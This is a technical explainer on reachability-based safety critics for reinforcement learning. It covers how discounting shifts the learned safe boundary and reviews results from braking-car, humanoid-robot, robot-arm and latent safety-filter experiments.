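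Multiplying all the margins by the same positive number is harmless because it multiplies every exact value by that number and leaves its sign unchanged. Any fixed threshold has to be multiplied by the same number. Chen and colleagues multiplied their margins by 100 in Safety Gym because the margins were small.

A risk can disappear from the value altogether. Suppose the state with margin 5, whose value is 0.8, follows with certainty from an earlier state with margin 0.5. The undiscounted update gives the earlier state min{0.5, 0.8} = 0.5, the same value it would get if failure were impossible. The average smallest margin over complete paths is lower, 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.35. In their survey, Ganai and colleagues describe the result of using the update under noise as the expected worst cost along the path, which they consider unsuitable for constraints that must never be broken. In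 this example, the update is even more optimistic than that expectation.

### Estimating a probability instead

RESPO avoids this problem by learning from violations alone. Ganai and colleagues define p(x) as the probability that a path from x under a given policy ever contains a violation. They prove that

p(x) = max{ C(x), average of p(x′) }

where C(x) is the failure label and the average covers the random actions as well as the random motion. If the agent is violating a constraint now, the probability is 1 whatever comes next. If it isn't, C(x) is 0 and the maximum simply returns the average. Taking the average before the maximum therefore loses nothing, whereas a graded margin can hide a later risk, as 0.5 did above. In the noisy example, p is 0.1 in the state with margin 5 and also 0.1 in the state before it.

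In training, RESPO also discounts p(x′). It balances reward and cost in each state by minimising

(1 − p) × (λ × expected cost − expected reward) + p × expected cost

where λ is a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. If λ = 5 and p = 0.1, reducing the cost by one unit is worth about 5.1 units of reward. At p = 0.9 it is worth 14. Where a violation is certain, the reward no longer counts, and the agent only tries to reduce the cost.

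The estimate p should describe the safest policy, because that policy may avoid failure from states where the current one fails. Ganai and colleagues therefore update p more slowly than the policy but faster than λ. When they changed p's learning rate by factors of 10 and 100 in either direction, the agents earned less reward. If p changed too fast, it described the current policy instead of the safest one, and if it changed too slowly, λ could grow very large in the meantime. They prove that, with suitable learning rates and under some further conditions, the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy for systems with finitely many states and actions.

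The drawback of this approach is that p is learned from labels, so a shrinking distance gives no warning. In their survey, Ganai and colleagues note that probabilistic methods can use HJ reachability only if the cost is binary. Under noise, a designer may therefore have to choose between a signal that warns before failure and a score with a clear meaning.

### Preparing for the worst case

A worst-case formulation keeps the distances but takes the minimum over next states instead of the average. In the noisy example, the worst next state has margin −1, so the value is min{5, −1} = −1 whether the safe margin is 1 or 0.05. The classification as safe or unsafe once again depends only on the signs of the margins.

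The disturbance must have a bound, and the bound must be correct. If the designer of the braking car allows for any deceleration limit between 4 and 5 m/s², the highest safe speed at 10 m is 8.9 m/s, which is correct for the weakest brakes in that range. If ice limits the car to 1 m/s², the bound is wrong and so is the boundary of the safe states. If the designer instead models the disturbance with a bell curve, which has no upper limit, there may be no safe states left. Ganai and colleagues' survey describes a method that estimates the bounds from observed motion using Gaussian processes, a statistical technique that also estimates the uncertainty in its predictions.

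A worst-case analysis ignores probabilities, so it treats a one-in-a-million failure the same as a one-in-ten failure. For the same reason, Ganai and colleagues consider it too conservative in a noisy system to count only states with zero probability of failure as safe. Even the best policy may have some chance of failing from a large part of the state space.

### States beyond the boundary

Even with a perfect signal and predictable motion, the critic can learn only from states in the data. When episodes end at failure, as they do in Chen and colleagues' double-integrator test, the data include few states outside the safe set.

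Some of these states are hard to reach. A particle that starts at rest must accelerate at its maximum rate for 1.62 of the 1.9 units between −1 and 0.9 to be moving right at speed 1.8 when it reaches 0.9. A random policy will almost never do this. The agent passes through unsafe states on the way to every failure, but often only briefly.

Ending the episode at failure also changes the values the critic learns. The braking car at 12 m/s has a value of −4.4 m only if it can continue through the wall until it stops. If the episode ends in the first failed state, the smallest recorded margin is the one in that state. The car reaches the wall at 6.6 m/s and moves about 13 cm in a step of 0.02 s, so that margin is between 0 and −13 cm. An error of 20 cm in the critic could then make an unavoidable crash look safe. Distances lose much of their advantage on the unsafe side of the boundary, because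 the value no longer keeps falling as the speed rises.

The simplest remedy is to let the episode continue after failure, if the simulator allows it. For example, a car can drive onto the grass while the simulator records its distance from the road, but it can't drive through a wall. The designer can also assign a large negative margin to failure, although this creates a jump in the value, or start some episodes in dangerous states.

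An agent that becomes safer also collects fewer examples of danger. Its network may forget what it learned from earlier crashes, a general problem that Ganai and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting in their survey. Chen and colleagues' racing agent trained for 250,000 steps and could store 250,000 transitions, so practically all its early mistakes were still available at the end. Chen and colleagues also started the training episodes at random places on the track.

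### An actor close to the best policy

A suboptimal safety actor makes the critic underestimate how safe a state is. For example, if the actor uses only 80% of the available braking, the highest speed the critic rates as safe at 10 m falls from 10 m/s to 8.9 m/s.

The error can be much larger if the actor hasn't learned an entire manoeuvre. Suppose a car at 12 m/s is 10 m from a narrow post. It can't stop in time, but it may be able to steer around the post. An actor that has learned only to brake straight ahead will crash, so the critic gives the state a negative value. The critic's slope at full braking may not point towards steering, so the actor can keep crashing from a state that is actually safe.

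An exact critic for a poor actor is still useful, because a positive undiscounted value means that this actor can avoid failure. But the critic finds the largest safe set only if the actor is near-optimal. With a learned opponent, like the one the survey reports for Hsu and colleagues' small robot car, the critic instead overestimates safety if the opponent misses the worst disturbance.

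## How does discounting move the learned boundary, and can that be corrected?

Even with an exact distance signal, predictable motion and a perfect actor, the HJ update can misplace the boundary when γ is below 1. The discount gives the equation a single solution, but it also lets large margins before a crash offset the crash. The error is always in the dangerous direction, because it gives some unsafe states positive values but never gives a safe state a negative one.

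### An error in one direction

The HJ update averages the present margin l(x) with min{l(x), max V(x′)}, which is never larger. The average therefore can't fall below the smaller number:

(1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max over u of V(x′) } ≥ min{ l(x), max over u of V(x′) }

This covers one update, and three steps extend it to the final solution.

1. Start with the true safety value V and apply the HJ update once. Since V satisfies the undiscounted equation, the result is (1 − γ) l(x) + γ V(x). The true value never exceeds the present margin, so the result is at least V(x) in every state.
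2. Apply the update again. Higher inputs can't produce lower outputs, so the values never fall from one round to the next.
3. The update is a contraction, so the rounds approach its only solution. That solution is therefore at least V(x) everywhere.

By the same argument, raising γ lowers the solution or leaves it unchanged. A critic with exact values therefore misclassifies no more unsafe states as safe at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.9.

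Consider a chain of five states with margins 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1, where the agent can only move towards failure. Every state has a true value of −1. We can solve the discounted update backwards from the failure state. At γ = 0.9, the fourth state gets 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, and the third gets 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.52. The second gets −0.168 and the first gets about 0.25, so discounting wrongly classifies the first state as safe.

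| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| HJ solution, γ = 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.17 | −0.52 | −0.80 | −1 |
| HJ solution, γ = 0.99 | −0.86 | −0.91 | −0.95 | −0.98 | −1 |

At γ = 0.9, the critic's value for state 1 is 0.25, which classifies the state as safe although failure is four steps away and unavoidable. More training doesn't help, because 0.25 is the exact solution for this γ. The sign of the value becomes correct once γ exceeds about 0.922.

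For the braking car, the bias can be much larger. Suppose the car is 10 m from the wall and brakes at 5 m/s², in a simulator that uses steps of 0.02 s and lets the car pass through the wall. Under full braking the margin never increases, so the HJ value is a weighted average of the margins along the path, with weight (1 − γ)γ^t on the margin t steps ahead. The car can stop in time from speeds up to 10 m/s, but the critic classifies speeds up to about 12 m/s as safe at γ = 0.99, and up to about 56 m/s (200 km/h) at γ = 0.9.

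The bias gets worse if episodes end at first contact. The car at 12 m/s reaches the wall after 54 steps with a final margin of only −4 cm. This can't offset the metres of clearance before it, so the car's value stays positive, at about 2.1 m for γ = 0.99 and 0.2 m for γ = 0.999. To correct the sign at γ = 0.99, the designer would have to record a margin below about −3.6 m at the crash, and crashes more steps away would need larger penalties.

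Raising the safety threshold is a crude correction because the size of the bias differs between states. If the car can pass through the wall, a threshold of 2.7 m restores the 10 m/s limit at a distance of 10 m for γ = 0.99, but it also classifies a car parked 2 m from the wall as unsafe.

### Raising γ, and what it costs

The usual correction is to raise γ towards 1 during training. The solution decreases as γ increases, so each stage starts from values that are slightly too high and has to lower them. Starting too high is better than starting too low, because the true value is the highest solution of the undiscounted equation. But the critic is too optimistic until the last stage ends, and it keeps the bias of the final γ. In the humanoid experiments of *λ-Reachability*, γ for the comparison critic was raised from 0.9 to only 0.99.

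Raising γ toward 1 makes the critic more sensitive to update errors. If every update adds an error of up to ε, the errors can accumulate to ε/(1 − γ). *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* derives a bound of the same form for errors from simulating motion in finite steps. The table compares the discounting bias for the braking car with the worst effect of a 1 cm error in every update.

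| γ | Highest speed accepted at 10 m | Largest accumulated error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 56 m/s | 10 cm |
| 0.99 | 12.0 m/s | 1 m |
| 0.999 | 10.2 m/s | 10 m |

The last column shows the worst case, in which all the errors are in the same direction, but it illustrates why designers can't simply choose γ = 0.9999. *λ-Reachability* describes stability and accuracy as "inherently coupled" in the HJ update, because a single number controls both.

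Capping the margins reduces the bias without changing γ, because it leaves less clearance to offset a later crash. It also leaves the true safe set unchanged. If the designer caps every margin in the chain at 1, the solution at γ = 0.9 is −0.31, −0.46, −0.62, −0.80 and −1, so all the signs are right. The sign is still wrong far enough from a crash. With margins of 1 before the crash and −1 after it, this happens from seven steps away at γ = 0.9 and from 69 steps away at γ = 0.99. A lower cap keeps the sign correct farther from the crash but discards more of the distance information.

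### Discounting towards a different level

Another approach changes what the discount does. A little algebra puts the HJ update in the form

V(x) = min{ l(x), (1 − γ) c + γ max over u of V(x′) }

with c = l(x). The discount pulls the value of the future towards the level c. As long as the present margin is positive, this pull can lift a negative future above zero. Other discounted formulations correspond to other choices of c.

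Akametalu's minimum discounted reward formulation came first. One version of this idea measures every margin downwards from a ceiling L, which is at least as high as the largest margin, and discounts the shortfall:

V(x) = L + max over policies of [ min over t of γ^t (l(x_t) − L) ]

Here c = L, which shifts the value more than the present margin does, so the bias is at least as large as with the HJ update. With L = 4 and γ = 0.9, the chain's first two states both get positive values. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Akametalu's formulation matches the true set only in the limit of no discounting. They explain that discounting a minimum over time can shift the boundary because late events get less weight.

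It doesn't have to shift the boundary, however. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator* discounts the margin itself, which corresponds to c = 0. The paper develops its theory for reaching a target and obtains the safety version by letting the agent maximise instead of minimise:

V(x) = max over policies of [ min over t of γ^t l(x_t) ]

V(x) = min{ l(x), γ max over u of V(x′) }

Multiplying a margin by γ^t shrinks it toward zero without changing its sign. A path's minimum discounted margin is therefore negative exactly when the path enters the failure set. The update is also a contraction with factor γ, because it still multiplies the next state's estimated value by γ.

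Solanki and colleagues give up the minimum and add up a cost instead. Their travel cost h is zero outside the failure set and negative inside it. In discrete steps, the safety version is

V(x) = h(x) + γ max over u of V(x′)

This is the ordinary Bellman update with h as the reward, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can learn the value function. The original formulation integrates e^(−ρt) h along the path in continuous time, where ρ is the discount rate per second. Solanki and colleagues require the target set to be open, which means it excludes its edge. Any entry then lasts for some time, whereas an instantaneous touch would add nothing to the integral.

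The next table shows the solutions to all four equations on the chain at γ = 0.9, first with no way to avoid failure and then with the option to stop in state 3. The travel cost is −1 per step in state 5.

| Method | Failure unavoidable from every state | Agent can stop in state 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | −1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 2, 2, 2, −1, −1 |
| Minimum discounted reward, L = 4 | 0.72, 0.36, −0.05, −0.50, −1 | 2.38, 2.20, 2, −0.50, −1 |
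| HJ update | 0.25, −0.17, −0.52, −0.80, −1 | 2.29, 2.10, 2, −0.80, −1 |
| Discounted margin | −0.66, −0.73, −0.81, −0.90, −1 | 0, 0, 0, −0.90, −1 |
| Travel cost | −6.56, −7.29, −8.10, −9, −10 | 0, 0, 0, −9, −10 |

The discounted margin and the travel cost get every sign right. But when the agent can stop, they give all three safe states a value of exactly 0.

### What exact signs cost

The zeros also occur outside the chain example. If an agent never fails, its discounted margins shrink towards zero, so their lower limit over an infinite future is 0 whether the agent stays 1 cm or 10 m from the obstacle. If it does fail, the lowest discounted margin is negative and comes from inside the failure set. Margins outside the failure set therefore don't affect the final value. By construction, they don't affect the travel cost either.

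In the first case of the chain, the discounted-margin values are the failure-label scores with the sign reversed. The method can still use the depth of a failure, which a label doesn't record, but it loses the warning that distances provide before a failure. It also has the other weaknesses of a label critic.

Solanki and colleagues prove that the value is negative on the states that can reach the target and zero on all others. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator* is less clear. It first describes the reachable set as the states with V ≤ 0 and later proves the result for V < 0. With a deadline, the two conditions usually differ only at the edge of the set. Over an infinite horizon, V ≤ 0 holds in every state, so only V < 0 picks out the states that can reach the target. The paper doesn't discuss what this means for a learned critic.

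Its main test of the boundary uses a Dubins car that drives at 1 m/s and has to avoid a disc. A network with two layers of 128 units learned the infinite-horizon value at a discount rate of 1 per second. The zero contour of the learned value aligned well with that of an undiscounted grid solution. This supports the claim about signs, but the evidence is a plot of the two contours, with no count of misclassified states. In theory the value should be 0 throughout the safe region, so the learned contour there depends on the network's small errors. It is especially sensitive to them because, with the reported settings, the margin is only about −0.025 at the centre of the disc, compared with close to 1 in the far corners.

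A deadline restores some of the information about distance to failure. If the agent has to stay safe for only three seconds and keeps a margin of 1 m throughout, a discount rate of 1 per second gives a positive value of about 5 cm, but its size mostly reflects the deadline.

Discounting the margin makes the value function easier to fit. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator* proves that a discount rate of at least K, the Lipschitz constant of the motion, stops the bound on the value's steepness from growing with the horizon, so the value is no steeper than the margin. If K is 2 per second, however, discounting at rate K shrinks the margin of a failure three seconds away to 0.25% of its original size.

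The paper also points out that longer Bellman steps speed up convergence. At a discount rate of 1 per second, reducing an error to 1% of its initial size takes about 460 sweeps with a step of 0.01 s and about 46 with a step of 0.1 s. The horizon in seconds is the same in both cases.

### Longer targets

*λ-Reachability* also looks further ahead in each update, but it varies how far. Instead of using only the next state, the learner takes a recorded stretch of n steps and finds the smallest margin on it. With the signs reversed to match the convention here, the target is

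y = min{ l(x_t), l(x_{t+1}), …, l(x_{t+n−1}), b }

where b is usually the critic's estimate at the end of the stretch, V(x_{t+n}). The learner draws n at random for each target, with

P(n = k) = (1 − λ) λ^(k−1)

so the average length is 1/(1 − λ), or 100 steps at λ = 0.99. It uses the critic's estimate only with probability δ^n. Otherwise it sets b so high that the minimum ignores it, and the target is simply the worst recorded margin.

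If λ = 0, every stretch is one step long. The average target is then δ min{l(x), V(x′)} + (1 − δ) l(x), which is the HJ update with γ = δ for a fixed policy. As λ approaches 1, the target approaches the worst margin on the whole recorded path, which is computed without the critic.

Separate parameters now control accuracy and stability. The solution approaches the undiscounted value as λ approaches 1, and the update remains a contraction for any δ below 1. Its contraction factor is the average of δ^n, which is about 0.50 for λ = δ = 0.99. The gap between an estimate and the solution falls to 1% of its initial size in seven exact sweeps, compared with 459 for the HJ update at γ = 0.99.

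*λ-Reachability* proves that the solution still errs towards "safe" when λ is below 1. But the bias is much smaller. With λ = δ = 0.99, the first state of the chain gets −0.997 instead of −0.86, and a crash 100 steps ahead on a steadily worsening path has a weight of 73% instead of 37%. For the braking car at 12 m/s, the value is about −3.3 m, while the HJ update at γ = 0.99 gives +4 cm and the true value is −4.4 m.

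Longer targets, however, restrict which data can be used. The HJ update can use steps from any policy, but a target computed over 100 steps reflects what the recorded policy did, including its mistakes. *λ-Reachability* therefore evaluates one fixed policy, and a negative value means that this policy will fail, though another might stay safe. Longer targets also depend more on chance events in the recording.

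The method's safeguards bias the safety estimates towards optimism early in training. The networks initially output strongly safe values for every state, and the learner uses the safer of two networks' estimates. Both measures keep a false alarm from spreading backwards through the targets, but they also mean that the critic can identify unsafe states only after training on recorded failures.

### Tests on a humanoid robot

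The experiments in *λ-Reachability* used a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot whose simulated version has 37 joints. The researchers trained a walking policy and kept it fixed. They then recorded 2,048 simulated robots for 1,000 steps each, applying a random disturbance at the start of each episode to push the robot towards failure.

In the first task, on flat ground, the robot failed if its body dropped below 0.2 m or tilted more than 45 degrees. The second task used rough ground with slopes and stairs, and the critic also received 187 height measurements of the terrain. In the third task, the robot also had to avoid balls launched at it from 2 to 5 m away at 3 to 6 m/s.

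The researchers compared their method with the HJ update and with a supervised critic trained directly on the worst later margin in each recording. They treated the supervised critic as an ideal reference because it needs recordings long enough to show whether the robot eventually fails.

The first number in each table cell is the average share of the time before a failure for which the critic gave a warning. The second is the share of states leading to failure that the critic classified as safe. All λ results use δ = 0.99.

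| Critic | Flat ground | Rough ground | Thrown balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| HJ update, γ from 0.9 to 0.99 | 22% / 49% | 22% / 60% | 23% / 60% |
| λ = 0 | 26% / 47% | 22% / 60% | 24% / 60% |
| λ = 0.5 | 57% / 32% | 52% / 45% | 45% / 48% |
| λ = 0.95 | 100% / 0.4% | 96% / 9% | 99% / 9% |
| λ = 0.99 | 100% / 0.2% | 98% / 6% | 99% / 6% |
| Supervised | 100% / 0.1% | 99% / 3% | 100% / 2% |

The critic with λ = 0 did about as well as the HJ critic, as expected if the two updates are nearly the same. Longer targets improved the warnings on every task.

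These numbers probably reflect learning speed more than bias in the final solution. Training lasted only 2,000 updates, and the slow-moving network copy that supplied the targets moved 5% of the way towards the current network every ten updates, so it lagged by about 200 updates. With one-step targets, information about a fall could travel back only about ten steps during training, apart from what the network generalised. Since the critics initially rated every state as safe, many of the missed states may be ones that this information hadn't reached. A much longer run of the HJ update would show how much of the gap remains.

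On flat ground with λ = 0.99, lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.5 raised the share of missed states from 0.2% to about 18%. Limiting the stretches to 50 steps instead of 200 made almost no difference there, and with thrown balls it raised the share from about 6% to 7.5%, so most failures in these tasks were probably not very far ahead.

The researchers then applied critics trained in simulation to recordings of a real G1 with 29 joints. They pushed the robot or threw balls at it, and a motion-capture system tracked the balls.

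| Critic | Real robot, pushed | Real robot, thrown balls |
|---|---|---|
| HJ update | 62% / 45% | 14% / 72% |
| λ = 0 | 74% / 32% | 41% / 54% |
| λ = 0.5 | 84% / 19% | 49% / 48% |
| λ = 0.99 | 81% / 20% | 74% / 31% |
| Supervised | 84% / 20% | 80% / 23% |

When people threw balls, even the best λ critic classified three in ten dangerous states as safe. When they pushed the robot, the critic with λ = 0.5 gave earlier warnings than the other λ critics, although its targets covered only two steps on average. *λ-Reachability* suggests that long targets rely on predictable motion, which a tracked ball's smooth path provides but noisy readings from the robot's own sensors don't. It recommends matching the average number of steps a target covers to the usual time before failure.

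The comparison with the HJ update is less fair on the real robot than in simulation. The λ critic used two networks and three extra training terms, one of which trained it directly to classify states as safe or unsafe. The HJ critic had one network and none of these terms. If the λ = 0 version kept the second network and the extra terms, they account for much of the improvement with thrown balls, from 14% to 41% of the possible warning time, and longer targets account for the rise from 41% to 74%. The listed settings give only one random seed, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

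## What can be done when no distance can be measured?

The HJ update needs a margin for every transition, whatever the discount. For a spilled drink or a torn bag, no sensor measures the distance to failure, and it isn't obvious what that distance would mean. A car with only a camera can't measure its distance from the kerb either, but that distance is well defined. The car's problem is much easier to solve, because the learner needs the distance only during training.

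### Distances that are available only in training

SAGE, the racing system, already works this way. Its critic sees only a camera image and the speed, while its training targets contain the distance. The critic therefore has to learn both how a view relates to distance and how that distance will change. In two of the views that Chen and colleagues show, the car coasts at 10 m/s with 3.62 m and 4.10 m to the edge. The critic's values for these views were 2.71 and 2.88, below the 3 m threshold, although both distances were above it.

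A critic can't use raw pixels efficiently, so a vision network first compresses each image into a list of numbers. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues compared networks that other groups had trained on large image collections in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025). Where the simulator supplied a true distance, they used it as l. In one such task, a car seen from above had to pass two obstacles. Without a filter, it spent about 8.2 steps per episode in a failure state. The best filter cut this to 0.6, and the car still reached its goal in 98% of episodes. In a harder task with an onboard camera, the filter with the fewest violations reduced them from 61 steps to 19, but the success rate fell from 100% to 24%.

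Both of these filters used fine-tuning, in which HJ training also adjusts the vision network. Fine-tuning reduced violations in 16 of the study's 18 comparisons with a frozen network. A network trained on general images may leave out details that matter for safety, and training with the HJ loss can restore them.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, let the user name the failure in a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". Their critic receives this sentence, two camera views and the state of a robot arm. In two of the tasks, l is the smallest distance between the arm and the named objects, minus a threshold. They also trained critics on exact object positions instead of images, which shows how much performance is lost by relying on images. The table gives averages over 50 scenes.

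| Filter | Collisions when moving a block | Collisions when wiping a table | Dirt wiped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 84% | 62% |
| Exact positions, one filter per object | 48% | 18% | 15% |
| Exact positions, one shared filter | 46% | 48% | 9% |
| Cameras, one filter per object | 56% | 58% | 6% |
| Cameras, one shared filter | 46% | 72% | 6% |

Using cameras made no difference to the shared filter's collision rate when the arm moved a block, but it made wiping much less safe. Exact distances in training therefore don't guarantee a good filter if the critic can't recover the geometry from its input. All the filters also prevented most of the wiping.

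To test whether the filter avoided only the object named in the sentence or every object, Tabbara and colleagues steered the arm towards a named object and then towards an unnamed one. In the block-moving task, the arm touched the named object in 26% of trials and the unnamed one in 74%. With objects that were not in the filter's training data, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the filter barely distinguished between them.

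In a third task, the robot had to stack coloured blocks in a given order. The margin was a fixed slack minus the gripper's distance to the block named next, so any position farther from that block than the slack counted as a failure. Designers can therefore express some instructions as distances even when the robot has nothing to avoid. With three blocks, camera input and the shared filter, every block the robot grasped was the correct next one in 80% of episodes, but it completed the stack in only 52%. The unfiltered controller, which always reached for the nearest block, scored 0% on both measures.

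Robots differ in shape, so the same hand movement can be safe for one arm and make another arm's elbow hit something. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a single critic for several two-armed robots, using colour and depth images and a description of each arm's links. The margin was the simulator's signed distance between spheres enclosing the robot and a box enclosing the obstacle. They trained five models, each on four robots, and tested each on those four and on the fifth.

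Without the filter, the planner did not account for an obstacle in its path and collided in 64.1% of episodes. With the filter, collisions fell to 39.8% on robots from the training set and 49.8% on robots left out of it. Results differed widely between robots. Collisions fell from 66.4% to 13.3% on the Aloha-AgileX robot, which was in the training set, but rose from 51.6% to 56.0% on the Piper robot when it was left out. Models trained on a single robot collided in 54.4% of episodes on the other robots. More variety in training seems to help, but results varied by about 8 percentage points between models, which is more than the gain from added variety.

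Discounting may explain some of the remaining collisions. Tabbara and colleagues used γ = 0.9 at 25 steps per second, which gives an effective horizon of 0.4 s. Their filter intervened only when a score was negative. Under these conditions, an exact HJ critic errs by rating unsafe states as safe.

### Latent safety filters

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. A distance to spilling would depend on the positions of the sweets, which the camera can't see, and on how the bag bends. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces both the distance and the simulator with learned models. Its method, the latent safety filter, has five steps.

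1. The researchers record the robot at work. For the sweets, they collected 1,300 recordings from two cameras, of which 1,000 showed random movements, 150 showed careful lifts and 150 showed spills.
2. They train a *world model*, which has two parts. An encoder turns each observation into a *latent state* z, a list of numbers that keeps what is needed to predict the next observation. A transition model predicts the next latent state z′ from z and an action.
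3. A person marks the frames in which the failure is visible. A small network then learns a margin l(z) that is positive for safe frames and negative for failed ones.
4. The learner freezes these models and trains a safety critic inside them. It encodes a recorded frame, lets the transition model imagine what follows from various actions, and applies the HJ update with z in place of x.
5. In use, the world model predicts the result of the proposed action, and the filter overrides the action if the predicted state's safety value is too low.

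The margin network in step 3 minimises

average over safe frames of max{0, δ − l(z)} + average over failed frames of max{0, δ + l(z)}

where δ is a positive number. With δ = 1, a safe frame that scores 0.2 adds 0.8 to its average, and a safe frame that scores 1 or more adds nothing. A failed frame adds nothing once it scores −1 or less. Without δ, the network could reduce the loss to zero by answering 0 everywhere.

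The critic trains entirely inside the world model, so its training causes no real spills. But the recordings must include failures, or the model can't predict them. Imagined paths also drift from reality as prediction errors add up, so in their simulated car test, Nakamura and colleagues stopped each path after 25 steps and started again from a recorded frame.

In that test, a car moved at a constant 1 m/s and had to steer around a disc. The latent critic learned from images, headings and failure labels, while a comparison critic received the exact position and an exact margin. Compared with a grid solution, the latent critic misclassified 2.4% of all states and the comparison critic 1.9%. However, the latent critic misclassified fewer unsafe states as safe (0.3% of all states against 1.1%). From 250 starting states where the car could stay safe, the latent policy kept it safe in 240 cases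 and the comparison policy in 246. So a margin learned from labels can work almost as well as an exact one, at least where images clearly show how close the car is to the obstacle.

The tests with sweets used a real robot arm. A policy that had learned a bad way of lifting the bag spilled at least one sweet in 11 of 15 attempts. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and in three of those only a single sweet fell out. A careful policy spilled one sweet in 15 attempts whether or not the filter was on, so the filter did not interfere with it.

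Marking the failed frames by hand takes work, and Nakamura and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, might do it instead. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven such models on 250 images of failures and 250 of non-failures, counting any disturbance of a named object as a failure. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly classified 56% of the failures and 95% of the non-failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 86% of the failures but also labelled 64% of the non-failures as failures, and two models detected no failures. A margin built from these answers would often have the wrong sign, so Tabbara and colleagues trained their language-conditioned filters on simulator distances.

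A similarity score can replace the classifier. The designer encodes a picture of the failure and sets the margin l to a threshold minus the similarity between that picture's latent state and the current latent state. The margin is negative when the similarity exceeds the threshold. The designer can change the failure set by changing the picture, without new labels. Tabbara and colleagues mention a filter called AnySafe that adapts to an image the user supplies while the robot is running.

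### Does a margin learned from labels keep the advantage?

Suppose the margin network learns its task perfectly and gives every safe frame exactly δ and every failed frame exactly −δ. The margin is then just a rescaled failure label. If episodes end at failure, the HJ critic ranks all states in the same order as SQRL, the standard label-based critic, and the advantage of using distances is lost. The loss permits this outcome because raising a safe frame's score above δ as the robot moves further from failure does not reduce the loss.

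Any advantage must therefore come from how the network fills in the values between clear successes and clear failures. A block that has begun to tip looks a little like a fallen one, so the network may give it a lower score than an upright block, even though both are labeled "safe". This warning comes only from the similarity between the images, so the network can't provide it if the failure gives no visible sign in advance.

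Nakamura and colleagues compared the two updates in a simulated task where a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. SQRL and the latent filter used the same world model and failure classifier, but SQRL learned from a binary failure signal and the HJ critic from the continuous margin.

| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
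| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| HJ critic on the learned margin | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Each row covers 50 attempts, so blocks toppled in 10 attempts with the HJ filter and in 11 or 14 with SQRL, a difference too small to show which is safer. The clearer difference is that SQRL could match the HJ filter's safety only by leaving most lifts unfinished. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that SQRL is extremely sensitive to its threshold. However, they report only one threshold for the HJ filter, 0.4, so the table doesn't show how sensitive that filter is. The results are some evidence, from a single task, that a graded margin helps even when it is learned only from labels.

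One can also check whether a learned margin behaves like a distance by correlating the two, as Tabbara and colleagues did in the pre-trained vision study. Even a margin with only two values would correlate with distance. If distances are spread evenly and a share p of the states are failures, the correlation is √(3p(1 − p)), which is 0.52 when a tenth of the states are failures and never exceeds 0.87. For the car seen from above, the correlations were mostly between 0.91 and 0.98, so the network had probably learned more than the labels. With four of the vision networks, the correlations were between 0.79 and 0.93 for the car with the onboard camera, but only between 0.24 and 0.60 in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator.

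These margins had help from a *gradient penalty*, an extra term in the loss:

average of (slope of l at a point − λ)²

The points lie between the latent states of failed and safe frames, and λ is the slope the designer wants. If the slope were exactly λ everywhere, l would be λ times the signed distance to the failure boundary, measured in the latent space. The penalty therefore pushes the classifier towards measuring distance between images as the encoder represents them, but two frames can be close together in the latent space and many metres or seconds apart in the world.

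The penalty makes the margin smoother. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), it drastically reduced the largest changes in the margin as a simulated car drove without a filter, and classification accuracy fell only slightly. The method also keeps the margin roughly between −1 and 1. Such a limit is harmless if the margin still varies within it. But if a squashing function gives almost every safe state a score between 0.99 and 1, the remaining differences are smaller than the critic's errors, so in practice the margin is again just a safe-or-unsafe label.

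A better margin doesn't always give a better filter. Tabbara and colleagues had only contact labels for a humanoid robot that had to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl, so the HJ critic learned from a classifier's output. Without a filter, the robot touched the bowl for 4.98 steps per episode. The best filter reduced this to 0.42, but four of the 19 filters increased it.

The best filter used the vision network DINO-CLS, which had one of the lowest correlations between margin and labels, at 0.45. DINO, which represents the same image with far more numbers, had a correlation of 0.62 when fine-tuned and 0.77 when not, but its filters allowed 1.9 to 4.6 steps of contact. The researchers suspect the longer representation dilutes the information the critic needs. High accuracy on single frames is therefore weak evidence that the critic will detect danger in time.

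Unfamiliar inputs are another weakness, because a learned margin and a learned world model both have to extrapolate, while a distance sensor still gives a correct reading in front of an unfamiliar object. Nakamura and colleagues trained their filter with red Skittles bags and then replayed a lift that would cause a spill. The filter still prevented the spill with green and purple Skittles bags and on a black tablecloth. It failed with Classic and Peanut M&M's, which come in stiffer bags. With the Classic bag, it began to intervene before the spill but couldn't prevent it. The researchers suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar to the old ones, but the transition model hadn't been trained on how they move.

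A gap in the recordings can also make the filter too cautious. When the simulated car's world model had learned only from driving straight and turning left, the critic classified states as unsafe if the car could escape them only by turning right.

### Language-model agents

The same update can train a guardrail for a language model that takes actions, such as buying things or giving driving instructions. Most guardrails check each output and block it if it seems harmful. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Refusal to Recovery* that blocking may itself be dangerous, because a driving agent that stops answering in front of an obstacle will hit it. Their system, ReGuard, is a small language model that reads a description of the situation, scores the agent's proposed action, and replaces it with another if the score is too low.

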